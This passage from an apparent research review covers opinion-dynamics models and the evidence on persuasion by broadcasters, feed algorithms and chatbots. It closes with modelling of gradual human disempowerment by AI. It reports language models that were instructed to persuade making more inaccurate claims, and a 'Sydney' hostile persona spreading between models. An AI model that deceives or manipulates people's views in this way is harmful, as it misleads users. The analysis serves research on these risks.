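| Fox News in 2000, viewers of at least half an hour | 12–28% | 0.13–0.39 |
| Fox News in 2000, Martin and Yurukoglu's model | 58% | 1.4 |
| Free *Washington Post* subscription | 11% | 0.12 |
| One 30-second political advertisement in a laboratory | 8% | 0.09 |

The first three rows describe the same channel and the same election, so the ratio depends heavily on how the audience is defined and how the effect is estimated. The advertisement has about the same ratio as several years of Fox News, probably because the experimenters showed it to people and then immediately asked how they would vote.

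Even an exact persuasion rate would not give λ/α reliably, because a vote shows only whether someone's opinion is above or below a threshold. Suppose people vote "yes" if their opinion is above 0.5. If they all start at 0.49 and a source at 1 moves them 2 per cent of the way towards it, they end just above 0.5, and the persuasion rate is 100 per cent. If they all start at 0.2 and the source moves them 30 per cent of the way, they reach only 0.44, and the persuasion rate is zero. A persuasion rate of 8 per cent could therefore come from a small movement among people near 0.5 or a large one among people further below it.

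Conversation introduces another error. If Fox News viewers persuaded neighbours who never watched it, the formula counts those neighbours as persuaded viewers, and the persuasion rate comes out too high. If viewers persuaded people in nearby towns without the channel, the difference between towns with and without it shrinks, and the rate comes out too low.

Martin and Yurukoglu's model avoids the first problem by estimating movement directly. Someone who watches a news channel for an hour a week moves about 5 per cent of the way towards the channel's position in a year. With one step per year, this is a source weight of about 0.05. The estimate depends on how they placed channels and voters on one ideological scale, but it is the closest of these results to a measurement of λ.

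### Why a few years do not reveal the long run

Where people end up depends on both the source weight and α. If everyone hears a source with λ = 0.05 and takes one step a year, they cover the following share of the distance.

| Time | α = 0 | α = 0.05 | α = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 4 years | 19% | 17% | 14% |
| 20 years | 64% | 44% | 20% |
| Eventually | 100% | 50% | 20% |

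After four years, roughly the time between the launch of Fox News and the 2000 election, a population that will eventually agree fully with the source has moved only two points further toward it than one that will stop halfway. None of these natural experiments is precise enough to detect such a difference, and the Brazilian study covers only a few days or weeks.

The source weight may also change as viewers learn. DellaVigna and Kaplan describe viewers who don't yet know how slanted a new channel is and take its praise of a candidate partly as evidence that the candidate is good. Once they recognise the slant, they discount such praise and the effect fades. Other viewers may never discount it enough, so the effect lasts for them. Both groups respond similarly at first. The effect of Fox News was no smaller in 2004 than in 2000, which favours lasting persuasion, although new viewers who had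 not yet recognised the slant could also have kept it up.

### Which models fit

Partial effects count against the simplest prediction, that everyone will soon agree with a dominant source, but they don't show that people are anchored, because plain averaging with several sources also leaves people between the sources' positions. Anchoring and competition can work together, since each rival adds its own weight to the total. With α = 0.1, a lone source with λ = 0.02 makes up 17 per cent of people's final opinion. Adding four rivals of the same weight reduces its share to 10 per cent. This drop matches the smaller effects of Fox News in towns with more channels and of NTV on people who used other sources.

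Bounded-confidence models, in which people ignore distant opinions, get little support. In Brazil, about 60 per cent of the voters whom Lula lost because of Globo's coverage switched to Collor, his opponent across the main political divide, and the rest cast invalid votes. Many of those who switched may have been close to undecided, so the result does not rule out bounded confidence, but it shows that a source can win votes directly from the opposing side. In Martin and Yurukoglu's model, Fox News affected the typical Democrat more than the typical Republican. This evidence is weaker because the model assumes that people move further when they start further from the source.

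The same model supports the idea that separate audiences polarize a population. When simulated viewers preferred channels near their own views, opinions formed two peaks over ten years, though the overall measure of polarization rose by only about 2.5 per cent. Without that preference, opinions stayed in a single group and drifted towards Fox News.

These studies have not tested for hysteresis. The absence of sudden jumps is not evidence against it, because in the Ising model a push below the critical level produces only a small change. Testing for it would require removing a broadcaster and seeing whether opinions returned, but most of these studies measure what happened when people gained access to one.

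Anchored averaging with competing sources therefore describes these results best overall, with biased assimilation added for audiences already hostile to the source. But most of these studies compare people a broadcaster reached with people it did not, and there is no comparison group if a source has reached everyone for decades. Researchers can still use accidents such as channel position to measure the effect of a few extra minutes of viewing. They have to extrapolate with a model to estimate the source's whole influence, as Martin and Yurukoglu did when they simulated the removal of Fox News.

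## How far do feeds and chatbots move people?

Researchers who study feeds and chatbots can randomly assign what each person sees, so they do not have to rely on accidents such as a cable company's contract. In their experiments, changes to a feed have moved attitudes by about a tenth of a standard deviation or less. A single conversation with a chatbot has moved them by around 10 points on a 100-point scale, but most of that effect fades within months.

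### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, users of X could choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed. That summer, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues recruited active American users, randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds, and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026). Of the 4,965 people who completed the final survey, 1,206 had previously used the chronological feed and 3,759 the algorithmic one. About half of each group had to switch, so the experiment measured the effect of turning the algorithm on separately from the effect of turning it off.

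The table gives the effects in standard deviations. For attitudes, a positive number means a more conservative position. Affective polarization is the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
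| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

A shift of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. In the raw answers, 25 per cent of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the Trump investigations unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

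The part of the experiment that switched the algorithm off was three times as large as the other part, so a small sample can't explain the lack of change. The reported p-value implies a 95 per cent interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 for the combined attitudes, which rules out a full reversal of 0.12 within seven weeks.

Republicans and independents accounted for most of the shift, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample is too small to be sure of this difference, but biased assimilation would predict it for a feed that leans conservative.

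### Accounts that stay followed

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to what the algorithm showed people and whom they then followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithmic one contained 20 per cent more conservative posts, 27 per cent more posts from political activists and 58 per cent fewer from news organizations. Users who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative activists. By the end, even their chronological feeds would have contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

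Users who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change the kinds of accounts they followed. The algorithm had already influenced which accounts those were, so their chronological feed was not neutral.

The evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the evidence for the shift itself. Only 556 of the people who started on the chronological feed let the researchers see whom they followed. Among them, switching to the algorithm raised the share who followed any conservative account from 8 to about 12 per cent, a difference of roughly ten people. Those who switched the algorithm on also differed from those who switched it off. They had actively chosen the chronological feed, and they were older and better educated on average. Reweighting the sample to remove such differences did not change the results, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

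The result resembles hysteresis, but hysteresis in the Ising model depends on conformity. A list of followed accounts would preserve the algorithm's influence even on a user with no friends to conform to.

The experiment also switched the algorithm off only for scattered individuals. About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithm at the start, so people who left it probably still heard from many contacts who used it. If people simply average their contacts' opinions with their own, those contacts could have kept the leavers' opinions in place.

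The effect may also fade slowly. In the Twitter study of climate opinions, people changed sides at a rate that would halve a majority's lead in about 26 weeks. At that rate, a shift of 0.12 would shrink by only 0.02 in seven weeks, too little for this experiment to detect. A better test would switch the algorithm on for a group of connected users, then off for all of them, and follow them for a year or more.

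### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence came from Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election. Andrew Guess and co-authors, working with the platforms' owner, Meta, moved users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. They spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists three related experiments, which removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. None had a detectable effect on polarization.

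The Meta and X results are compatible, because Guess and colleagues only switched the algorithm off, and that had no effect on X either. If Facebook's algorithm had already influenced whom people followed, a chronological feed would have preserved part of that influence. Gauthier and colleagues point out that a 2018 experiment in which people left Facebook altogether did reduce polarization. This fits their explanation, because people who leave the platform also stop seeing the accounts they follow there.

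But nobody has reported switching the algorithm on for Facebook users who had not been using it, so its effect may be smaller. The algorithm could also push users in different directions, so that large individual shifts cancel out in the average, as in the model of Lanzetti and colleagues.

The direction in which X's algorithm moves users may depend on the time and place. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever holds attention, which happened to be conservative content in this case. If he is right, the same algorithm could move opinion the other way in another country.

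### Moving hostile posts up and down

Switching to a chronological feed changes many things at once, most of which may have nothing to do with polarization. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, changed only how much people saw of one kind of post. Their browser extension intercepted the algorithmic feed on X, and a language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or antidemocratic attitudes. These made up about a tenth of what people saw. The extension moved such posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 people, and added more of them in another, with 529 people. It changed the feeds for seven days in summer 2024.

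People who saw fewer hostile posts rated the other party 2.1 degrees warmer on a 0–100 scale than their control group did, and those who saw more of them rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Both confidence intervals only just exclude zero. Anger and sadness changed while people were reading, but the researchers found no such difference in the survey afterwards.

Here, removing content had about as much effect as adding it, unlike in the X experiment. This is probably because the extension moved hostile posts down no matter who wrote them, including accounts the user followed. The result suggests that feelings towards the other party are not fixed, although Piccardi and colleagues didn't measure whether the change lasted.

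Stray and colleagues tested whether such effects hold over a longer period. From September 2024 to February 2025, 9,386 people used an extension on Facebook, Reddit and X that either left their feeds unchanged or applied one of five new ranking rules. Two of the rules favoured constructive posts, and another added reliable news. On average, the new rules reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's ratings of the two parties by 1.5 degrees.

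Six months of treatment therefore had no larger effect than one week did in Piccardi's study. The comparison is rough, because the rules were different and the extension couldn't change feeds on phones. Still, a change of 2 degrees a week would have accumulated to about 50 degrees in six months. The small total favours models in which something, such as anchoring, limits how far people move.

### A conversation with a chatbot

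Conversational AI can present one person with far more arguments than a feed usually does. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025; final version in *Science*), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 language models instructed to argue for a particular position. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, people moved 9.4 points towards the model's position on a 100-point scale, relative to people who had no persuasive conversation. Those who had initially disagreed moved 15.2 points, which counts against the idea that people ignore distant opinions, although they also had more room to move.

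Most of the persuasive effect did not depend on conversation. A fixed 200-word message written by the same model moved people about 7 points, while a conversation moved them a little over 10. Giving the model information about the person it was addressing added less than half a point on average.

Also in 2025, Hause Lin and co-authors reported in *Nature* that dialogues with AI can shift voters' preferences. These studies left open whether a skilled person could do as well. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared frontier models with several kinds of human persuader, most of whom could win prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved people, relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

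| Persuader | Average shift, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written in their place. The first two studies tested 275 people, from every group except the canvassers, and none had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

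The models' advantage came from writing more text, faster. They wrote 294 words per reply, almost instantly, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited a model to the debaters' length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The setting favoured the models because people had to type and could not paste in prepared text. People might do better face to face or with someone who already trusts them.

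Another experiment measured behaviour by giving people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional fundraisers. The amounts were small, so the result may not extend to larger donations or to votes.

### How much remains

In the 2025 experiments, 36 to 42 per cent of a conversation's effect remained after one month. For the later study, Hackenburg and Wagner's team contacted people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable either.

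If opinions returned to a fixed anchor at a constant rate, and 40 per cent of the shift remained after one month, only 1 per cent would remain after five. About 14 per cent of the AI's effect remained. This suggests that one conversation may slightly move the anchor itself, but the comparison is only suggestive because the studies used different models and issues.

How far people eventually move could depend mostly on how often they talk to the AI. Suppose each conversation closes a fifth of the remaining gap to the AI's position, and movement fades at a constant rate that leaves 40 per cent after a month. In the long run, someone who talks to the AI once a month would be 29 per cent of the way to its position after each conversation. The figure is 56 per cent for weekly conversations and 89 per cent for daily ones. This assumes that the hundredth conversation on an issue persuades as well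 as the first, which is unlikely. In the Groningen experiments, even a second exposure had less effect. Few people would also choose to discuss the same policy every day.

### The cost in accuracy

The instructions that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. In the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, telling models to supply facts and evidence raised the average shift from 8.3 to 10.6 points. For one version of GPT-4o, the same instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78 to 62 per cent. In the most persuasive combinations of model and method, about 30 per cent of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16 per cent on average.

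False claims do not seem to cause the extra persuasion. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that produces many claims quickly probably just gets more of them wrong.

People rarely noticed false claims. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of false claims in a conversation and people's sense that their partner had made things up. Distrust may therefore not limit a dominant source, since listeners who judge a source by its record have to recognise its errors. Whether AI leaves people worse informed also depends on what it replaces, and some models were more accurate than the human persuaders.

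### Broadcaster or recommender?

A chatbot that argues with each person separately but favours the same position with everyone combines features of a broadcaster and a recommender. Its effect on the population is closer to a broadcaster's, because it pulls everyone towards that position however it words its arguments. Since a fixed message achieved about two thirds of the effect of a conversation and personal information added little, the single-source formula is a reasonable first approximation.

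The chatbot's reach is more like a recommender's. It may persuade people who would avoid a partisan channel, because users bring it their own questions and it can answer a sceptic's particular objections. If it remembers users and adapts its answers to agree with them, its position also varies from person to person, and a model with algorithmic curation fits better.

X's feed algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent for Democrats and from 52.4 to 54.2 per cent for Republicans and independents, as a broadcaster with one leaning would. But it also showed both groups more activists from their own side.

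The persuasion experiments measure how persuasive models can be when instructed to persuade. Ordinary assistants have no such instruction, and their leaning may be slight. Hackenburg and Wagner's team warn that companies that supply these models could gain influence by deciding which positions the models will argue for, even if every campaign had equal access to them.

### Years, networks and universal use

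The longest of these feed experiments lasted six months, and the longest follow-up after a conversation was ten months. No experiment has kept people randomly assigned to a feed or an assistant for years, so estimates of the long-run effect still have to come from a model.

Most of these experiments also treat individuals whose friends are untreated. In the averaging model with α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, and everyone starting from the same opinion, a person moves 2 per cent of the way towards a new source if none of their contacts hear it, and 17 per cent if everyone does. In that case, an experiment on scattered individuals would understate the full effect by a factor of about eight. Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to have a larger effect than their experiment did, for similar reasons and because creators would adapt to the new ranking.

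Researchers often suppress influence between users because it would blur the comparison between groups. *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, a 2026 study of comment sections, reached about a million Facebook users in one campaign and used a filter to hide all new comments, so that users who saw the same post would affect each other less. This makes the effect easier to estimate but leaves out the interaction that opinion models describe.

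Simulation can fill this gap only by assuming the missing responses. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates chronological feeds for varying shares of a network. Without the algorithm, simulated users engage less on average and spread their attention more evenly among the accounts they already follow. They can see only accounts they have retweeted before, so the simulation can't show how they would find new ones.

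When nearly everyone uses a system, researchers have no unaffected population to compare its users with. They could assign people to different AI assistants for a year and compare their opinions, which would show the effects of differences between the assistants. But they couldn't detect the effect of a bias that all the assistants shared, because every group would be exposed to it.

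## Can these models supply the cultural part of a disempowerment model?

One influential argument depends on where opinions end up after decades of life with AI, which experiments cannot show. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their societies without any sudden takeover, as AI systems gradually replace them in the economy, the state and culture. Opinion models could represent the cultural part of this process, but the opinions in them would have to both influence and be influenced by money and political power. Most models so far include neither effect.

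### The argument about culture

According to Kulveit and colleagues, economies, states and cultures serve people for two reasons. People steer them, for example by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also need people to function, since firms depend on workers and customers, and governments depend on taxpayers, officials and soldiers. AI could end this dependence. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to listen to its citizens, as in some states funded by oil revenue.

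The argument about culture is based on an analogy with evolution. Ideas, habits and stories have always needed people to pass them on. They tend to spread with the communities they help and disappear with the people they ruin, which has roughly limited the harm a lasting idea can do. But AI systems can now write stories, choose what people see and keep them company. If AI systems come to pass on most of culture, an idea could spread because it suits them, even if it harms people. AI could also produce and test new ideas faster than societies learn to resist the harmful ones.

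Kulveit and colleagues give the early example of "Sydney", a moody and sometimes hostile personality that appeared in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users shared their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and this material entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models can now reproduce the personality after a few lines of prompting. The example shows that a pattern can pass from one AI system to another, but people did much of the spreading because they found the story interesting.

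Problems in one system can also damage the others. The tobacco industry spent decades using its money to influence laws and public attitudes, and companies that profit from replacing people with AI could do the same. Remedies can backfire too. A state that controls what its citizens see in order to protect them from AI propaganda gains power over what they think.

Kulveit and colleagues make this case without quantifying the links between systems. If the links are strong enough, a change in one system could grow as it spreads to the others until people permanently lose their influence; otherwise, it would fade. A mathematical model can help work out how strong the links would have to be.

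### Inputs and outputs

An appendix to *Gradual Disempowerment* lists the ways in which the three systems affect one another. Four of the links involve culture.

| Link | Examples |
|---|---|
| Economy to culture | Advertising, ownership of media and platforms, patronage of the arts |
| State to culture | Limits on expression, school curricula, public funding |
| Culture to state | Votes, pressure for reform, politicians' own beliefs |
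| Culture to economy | What people buy, which careers they choose, stigma against an industry |

A cultural module would turn the first two links into changes in a few variables, and those variables into votes and demand. Plausible variables are the level of support for a policy, how divided people are, how much they trust the dominant source, and how much of their culture they still make themselves. Opinion models provide support and division, and also trust if λ depends on it. None of the models described so far includes how much of their culture people make themselves.

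The political and economic parts of a disempowerment model may need different statistics about the same population's opinions. Suppose people vote "yes" if their opinion is above 0.5. If everyone is at 0.45, nobody votes "yes". If 45 per cent are at 1 and the rest at 0, the mean is still 0.45, but "yes" gets 45 per cent of the vote. Demand for a product would be the same in both populations if people spent in proportion to their opinion of it.

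### From many agents to a few variables

Averaging is the easiest rule to reduce. If everyone has the same α and λ and is equally influential, the earlier formula for the mean contains no individual opinions, so one variable can replace a million agents without error. If some people are more influential than others, the mean weighted by influence follows the same equation. But elections count everyone equally, so the module would still need a way to convert the weighted mean into an unweighted one.

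This reduction fails under bounded confidence. The table shows four populations with the same mean, ε = 0.3 and a source at 0.75.

| Starting opinions | Mean | Variance | Final mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Half at 0, half at 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Half at 0.2, half at 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.475 |
| 18% at 0, 64% at 0.5, 18% at 1 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.615 |

In the first population, everyone is close enough to the source to follow it. In the second, the people at 1 move down to 0.75 and the people at 0 ignore the source, so the mean falls even though the source is well above it. Adding the variance as a second variable doesn't solve the problem, because the last two populations have the same mean and variance but end up with different opinions.

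A more reliable method is to keep track of the whole distribution. Let ρ(x, t) be the density of people at opinion x, and v(x, t) the speed at which the influence rule moves someone there. Since people change position on the scale but never leave it,

∂ρ/∂t = −∂(ρv)/∂x

A computer can solve this equation by dividing the opinion scale into, say, 50 intervals and calculating the flow between neighbouring ones. This requires far fewer variables than modelling a million agents, but still too many to analyse by hand. The equation also assumes a very large population in which anyone can meet anyone.

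Networks create a further difficulty, because who hears whom can depend on what people have already heard. Biondi and colleagues prove that their model of opinions carried by reshared posts has no exact equation in terms of average opinions alone. For example, suppose Ben's opinion is 0.2 and rises to 0.6 if a post reaches him, which happens half the time. His average opinion is 0.4, but Carla hears from him only when he reshares the post, so she always hears 0.6. Using his average would underestimate his influence on her. Biondi and colleagues ignore this correlation to get a simple equation and then compare its results with full simulations, a check that any reduced cultural module would need.

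### Separating fast from slow change

If one variable changes much faster than another, a modeller can treat the fast one as if it had already settled. With α = 0.1 and λ = 0.02, the mean opinion covers half the distance to its resting point in about five steps. If a step is a week and economic power takes years to change, the module can simply use the resting point. If a step is a year, opinions may change no faster than the economy, and the shortcut would then give wrong answers.

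The shortcut also needs care in models with hysteresis, where opinion depends on the population's previous majority as well as the push, so the module has to store that majority.

### Existing models of people and AI

A loop between people and AI is the subject of Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*. People hand some of their thinking to AI, the text that AI generates lowers the quality of shared data, and models trained on that data become less capable. Let H be human cognitive capacity, Q data quality, M model capability and u the share of thinking that people hand over. With some constants combined, the equations are

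dH/dt = a(1 − u) − b u H + r_H

dQ/dt = c H − d u M + r_Q

dM/dt = e Q − f u M + r_M

where the r terms represent outside help from education, data curation and technical innovation.

The paper reports a critical level of reliance on AI, u, at which a healthy state becomes unstable and a degraded one replaces it, but its equations do not support this. For any fixed u, they are linear and have a single equilibrium, which is stable whenever u is above zero. Increasing u moves that equilibrium smoothly. With a = b = 1 and no outside help, human capacity settles at (1 − u)/u, which is 4 for u = 0.2, 1 for u = 0.5 and 0.25 for u = 0.8. If people later rely on AI less, their capacity recovers completely. The reported threshold is the point where the data quality curve changes slope most sharply, and the curve is still smooth there.

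The equations also imply that more technical innovation (r_M) would leave model capability (M) unchanged in the long run and only lower data quality, because M settles at a level that does not depend on r_M. The paper doesn't mention this, and it recommends more innovation as a way to make models more capable.

A real tipping point would require u to depend on the other variables. Suppose people hand over 80 per cent of their thinking when their capacity is below 1 and 20 per cent when it is above 1. Capacity then settles at 0.25 or 4, depending on where it starts. Wu, Kang and colleagues call their model conceptual and don't claim to have validated it, so this is a problem with its logic, not its fit to data.

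*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) assumes that human decision-making capacity cannot recover once lost. It models governments that delegate decisions to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Human capacity, C, shrinks by 8 per cent a year under full delegation and by another 9 per cent if nobody uses it. The equation has no term for training or recruitment, so C can never rise.

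Sahoo concludes that ordinary reforms would delay the loss of capacity by about a decade but not prevent it. The conclusion depends on the missing term. Suppose training closes a share g of the gap to full capacity each year. Under full delegation, and leaving out the effect of disuse, capacity settles at

g / (g + 0.08)

of its full level. That is one half for g = 0.08 and one third for g = 0.04, and it is zero only if there is no training at all. The paper also claims to cover economic, political and cultural systems, but its equations contain no cultural variable.

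The most careful of these models, *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues, 2026), is about intelligence. It tracks two human abilities, reasoning in unfamiliar situations and accumulated knowledge, which support each other. Without AI, reasoning settles at about 88 and knowledge at about 105 on a scale like that of IQ tests. AI can strengthen or weaken each ability and its support for the other, and these effects grow as machine capability rises relative to human ability. Machine capability adjusts quickly to a ceiling that depends partly on people's abilities, so the researchers set it equal to that ceiling, which reduces the model from three variables to two.

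The same equations can produce improvement or decline. Suppose AI speeds up the loss of reasoning by a proportion n and increases the contribution of reasoning to knowledge by a proportion p. Knowledge and reasoning both fall if p is less than n. If p is between n and 1.89n, knowledge rises while reasoning falls. If p is above 1.89n, both rise, because the extra knowledge strengthens reasoning more than AI weakens it.

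The model also has a tipping point. If AI weakens reasoning's contribution to knowledge strongly enough, the stable state eventually disappears as machines become more capable. The effect of AI depends on the ratio of machine to human ability, so as people's abilities fall, the ratio rises and AI weakens them further. Jolakoski and colleagues found that recovery from small disturbances slows near this point, which could serve as a warning if someone were able to measure it.

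Other results are implausible. With a different combination of effects, the abilities rise and fall in a cycle of about 31 years, with reasoning scores ranging from 9 to 43 on a scale where 100 is average. The researchers present this as a possible result of the equations, not a forecast. They varied the strength of AI's effects because there are no long-term data for estimating it.

Short experiments can at least show that the effect of an AI tool depends on its design. Jolakoski and colleagues cite a trial with nearly 1,000 Turkish high-school students, in which unrestricted help from GPT-4 raised scores on practice problems by about 48 per cent. On a later exam without AI, these students scored 17 per cent lower than students who had practised without it. A version designed as a tutor raised practice scores even more, with no significant loss in the exam. A single parameter for "the effect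 of AI" would therefore be misleading.

None of these three models includes people who disagree, a media owner or a link from wealth to influence. They are useful as examples of how to reduce a system to a few variables, and of how easily a modeler can assume the decline the model is supposed to explain.

### The climate precedent

Climate researchers have already connected models of human behaviour to models of other systems. In *Linking models of human behaviour and climate alters projected climate change* (2018), by Brian Beckage and co-authors, extreme weather leads people to cut emissions, which then affects the weather. The climate model alone projected 4.9 °C of warming by 2100, while the combined model projected between 3.4 and 6.2 °C, depending on how people responded. Frances Moore and co-authors (2022) simulated 100,000 futures with a model that connects public opinion, politics,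 technology costs and emissions. The main groups of futures ranged from 1.8 to 3.6 °C of warming. Public perceptions and the responsiveness of political institutions helped explain the differences.

Connecting the models made emissions a result that depended on opinion, where researchers had previously fed them into the climate model as an assumption. *Social dynamics can delay or prevent climate tipping points* (2025) continues this work and, as its title indicates, finds that social change can affect whether the climate reaches a tipping point.

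In *Tipping to Climate Action* (2025), a committed minority tries to overturn a social convention of doing nothing about the climate. The date it succeeds has a large effect on later temperatures. But the researchers chose the parameters to make opinion tip in about half of the simulations, so the proportion that tipped is not a finding. They describe the results as qualitative and the model as a toy.

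The title of *When Simple is Enough, Binary Models Capture Social Complexity* (2025) claims that yes-or-no opinions are enough for models of people and their environment. If this holds for climate policy, it may be because the main social question there, whether to cut emissions, is close to a yes-or-no choice. It is less clear which single question would represent a culture.

Climate models also have a physical part that researchers can test against measured temperatures. In a disempowerment model, the economic and political parts would be about as uncertain as the cultural one. Errors in one part would feed into the others, with no well-tested part to limit them.

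### A minimal module

An Ising-type module can show what the connection between culture and the economy adds. All the numbers below are invented. Let m be average opinion on whether to hand more decisions to AI systems, from −1 if everyone is against it to +1 if everyone is in favour. Let P be the share of economic power held by companies that profit from the change. Opinion follows the Ising rule described earlier, with conformity J, randomness T and a field that depends on economic power:

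h = kP − r

Here k is the push that economic power can buy through advertising, platform ownership and the design of AI assistants. The constant r is an opposing push from schools, unions or religious communities.

Opinion also affects economic power, because a favourable public brings friendlier laws and more customers. The share of people in favour is (1 + m)/2, and P slowly moves towards

p₀ + p₁(1 + m)/2

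where p₀ is the power these companies would have with no public support, and p₁ is the extra power that unanimous support would give them.

Once P has settled, putting it into the rule for opinion gives

m = tanh(((J + kp₁/2)·m + kp₀ + kp₁/2 − r)/T)

This is the original Ising rule with conformity raised from J to J + kp₁/2. The loop through the economy therefore has the same effect as stronger conformity, even though nobody pays more attention to their neighbours.

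When J = 0.4 and T = 0.5, conformity is too weak to sustain a majority, and opinion by itself has no memory. With k = 2 and p₁ = 0.4, the loop doubles the effective conformity to 0.8, which is enough to sustain a majority. The table shows the share of people in favour as better technology gradually raises p₀, with r = 1.

| Power without public support (p₀) | In favour, starting from low support | In favour, starting from high support |
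|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2% | 2% |
| 0.25 | 3% | 89% |
| 0.30 | 5% | 95% |
| 0.35 | 11% | 97% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 98% |

Support stays low until p₀ reaches about 0.37, then rises to almost 100 per cent. If a regulator then lowered p₀ to 0.30, 95 per cent of people would still be in favour, compared with 5 per cent at the same value before the rise. To undo the change, the regulator would have to lower p₀ below about 0.23.

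This is the strongest argument for using opinion models in this way. Kulveit and colleagues argue in prose that culture and the economy can trap each other, and the module shows that this can happen even when neither would stay trapped on its own. It also gives a condition for the trap, J + kp₁/2 > T, which researchers can dispute one term at a time. Writing an argument as equations also exposes errors, as it does for the threshold of Wu, Kang and colleagues.

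However, the result depends on the influence rule. Suppose people instead follow anchored averaging, with α = 0.1 and a mean initial opinion of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The source is at 1 and has weight λ = 0.1P. If P stays at 0.3, the mean settles at 0.38. If support adds to power, so that P = 0.3 + 0.4x̄, it settles at 0.46. This feedback moves opinion closer to the source, but there is still only one resting point, because each increase in λ moves opinion less than the one before. If the companies lost their power, mean opinion would return to its initial value.

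Anchored averaging has better experimental support for ordinary disagreement, so this kind of lock-in is far from certain. It would require strong conformity on the question at issue, or anchors that move towards people's current opinions. A module for long periods should therefore let the anchor change slowly.

### Values and AI authors

Critics can reply that the module leaves out most of culture. The variable m represents the answer to one question, but people also have values, such as privacy, loyalty and fairness, which can conflict and change in meaning. A population might continue to agree that "people should be in charge" while wanting less and less from being in charge. Kulveit and colleagues note that culture shapes people's preferences as well as reflecting them, and that the modern Western idea of individual freedom would have made little sense in many earlier cultures.

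*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people notice when they lose their jobs or their votes stop counting, but may not notice a change in what they want. If so, a module based on opinion polls could show high satisfaction in a population whose preferences had been captured.

Opinion models also assume that only people hold and pass on opinions. A model of the evolutionary argument would have to let AI systems pass on ideas too. Suppose each copy of idea A leads to 1.2 new copies when people pass it on and 1.0 when AI systems do. For idea B, the figures are 1.0 and 1.5. If AI systems account for a share s of transmission, A grows by a factor of 1.2 − 0.2s and B by a factor of 1 + 0.5s. B spreads faster once s exceeds 0.2/0.7, or about 29 per cent.

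In this example, the idea that people prefer loses ground because people no longer do enough of the transmission, even though their preferences never change and AI systems don't persuade anyone. The Ising module can't represent this, since in that module AI affects culture only by pushing on human opinion. Letting h depend on which ideas are most common could combine the two, but it would add parameters that nobody has measured.

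### Would people resist?

Another objection, made by Jedlička (2026) in *Why do we need social singularity?*, is that gradual scenarios include only feedback that makes matters worse. Jedlička argues that people who are losing influence interpret what is happening to them, organise against it and change its course. The paper mentions the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who made AI an issue in their 2023 strike.

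The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who discuss regulation and cultural resistance and explain why both might fail. They also argue that police equipped with AI could stop protests from growing into a threat to the government. But they say little about organised opposition before police have such tools, when it might still succeed.

The minimal module can include opposition. Suppose the push against AI grows as the companies become more powerful, so that r = r₀ + bP. The net effect of economic power on opinion is then k − b, and the condition for lock-in becomes

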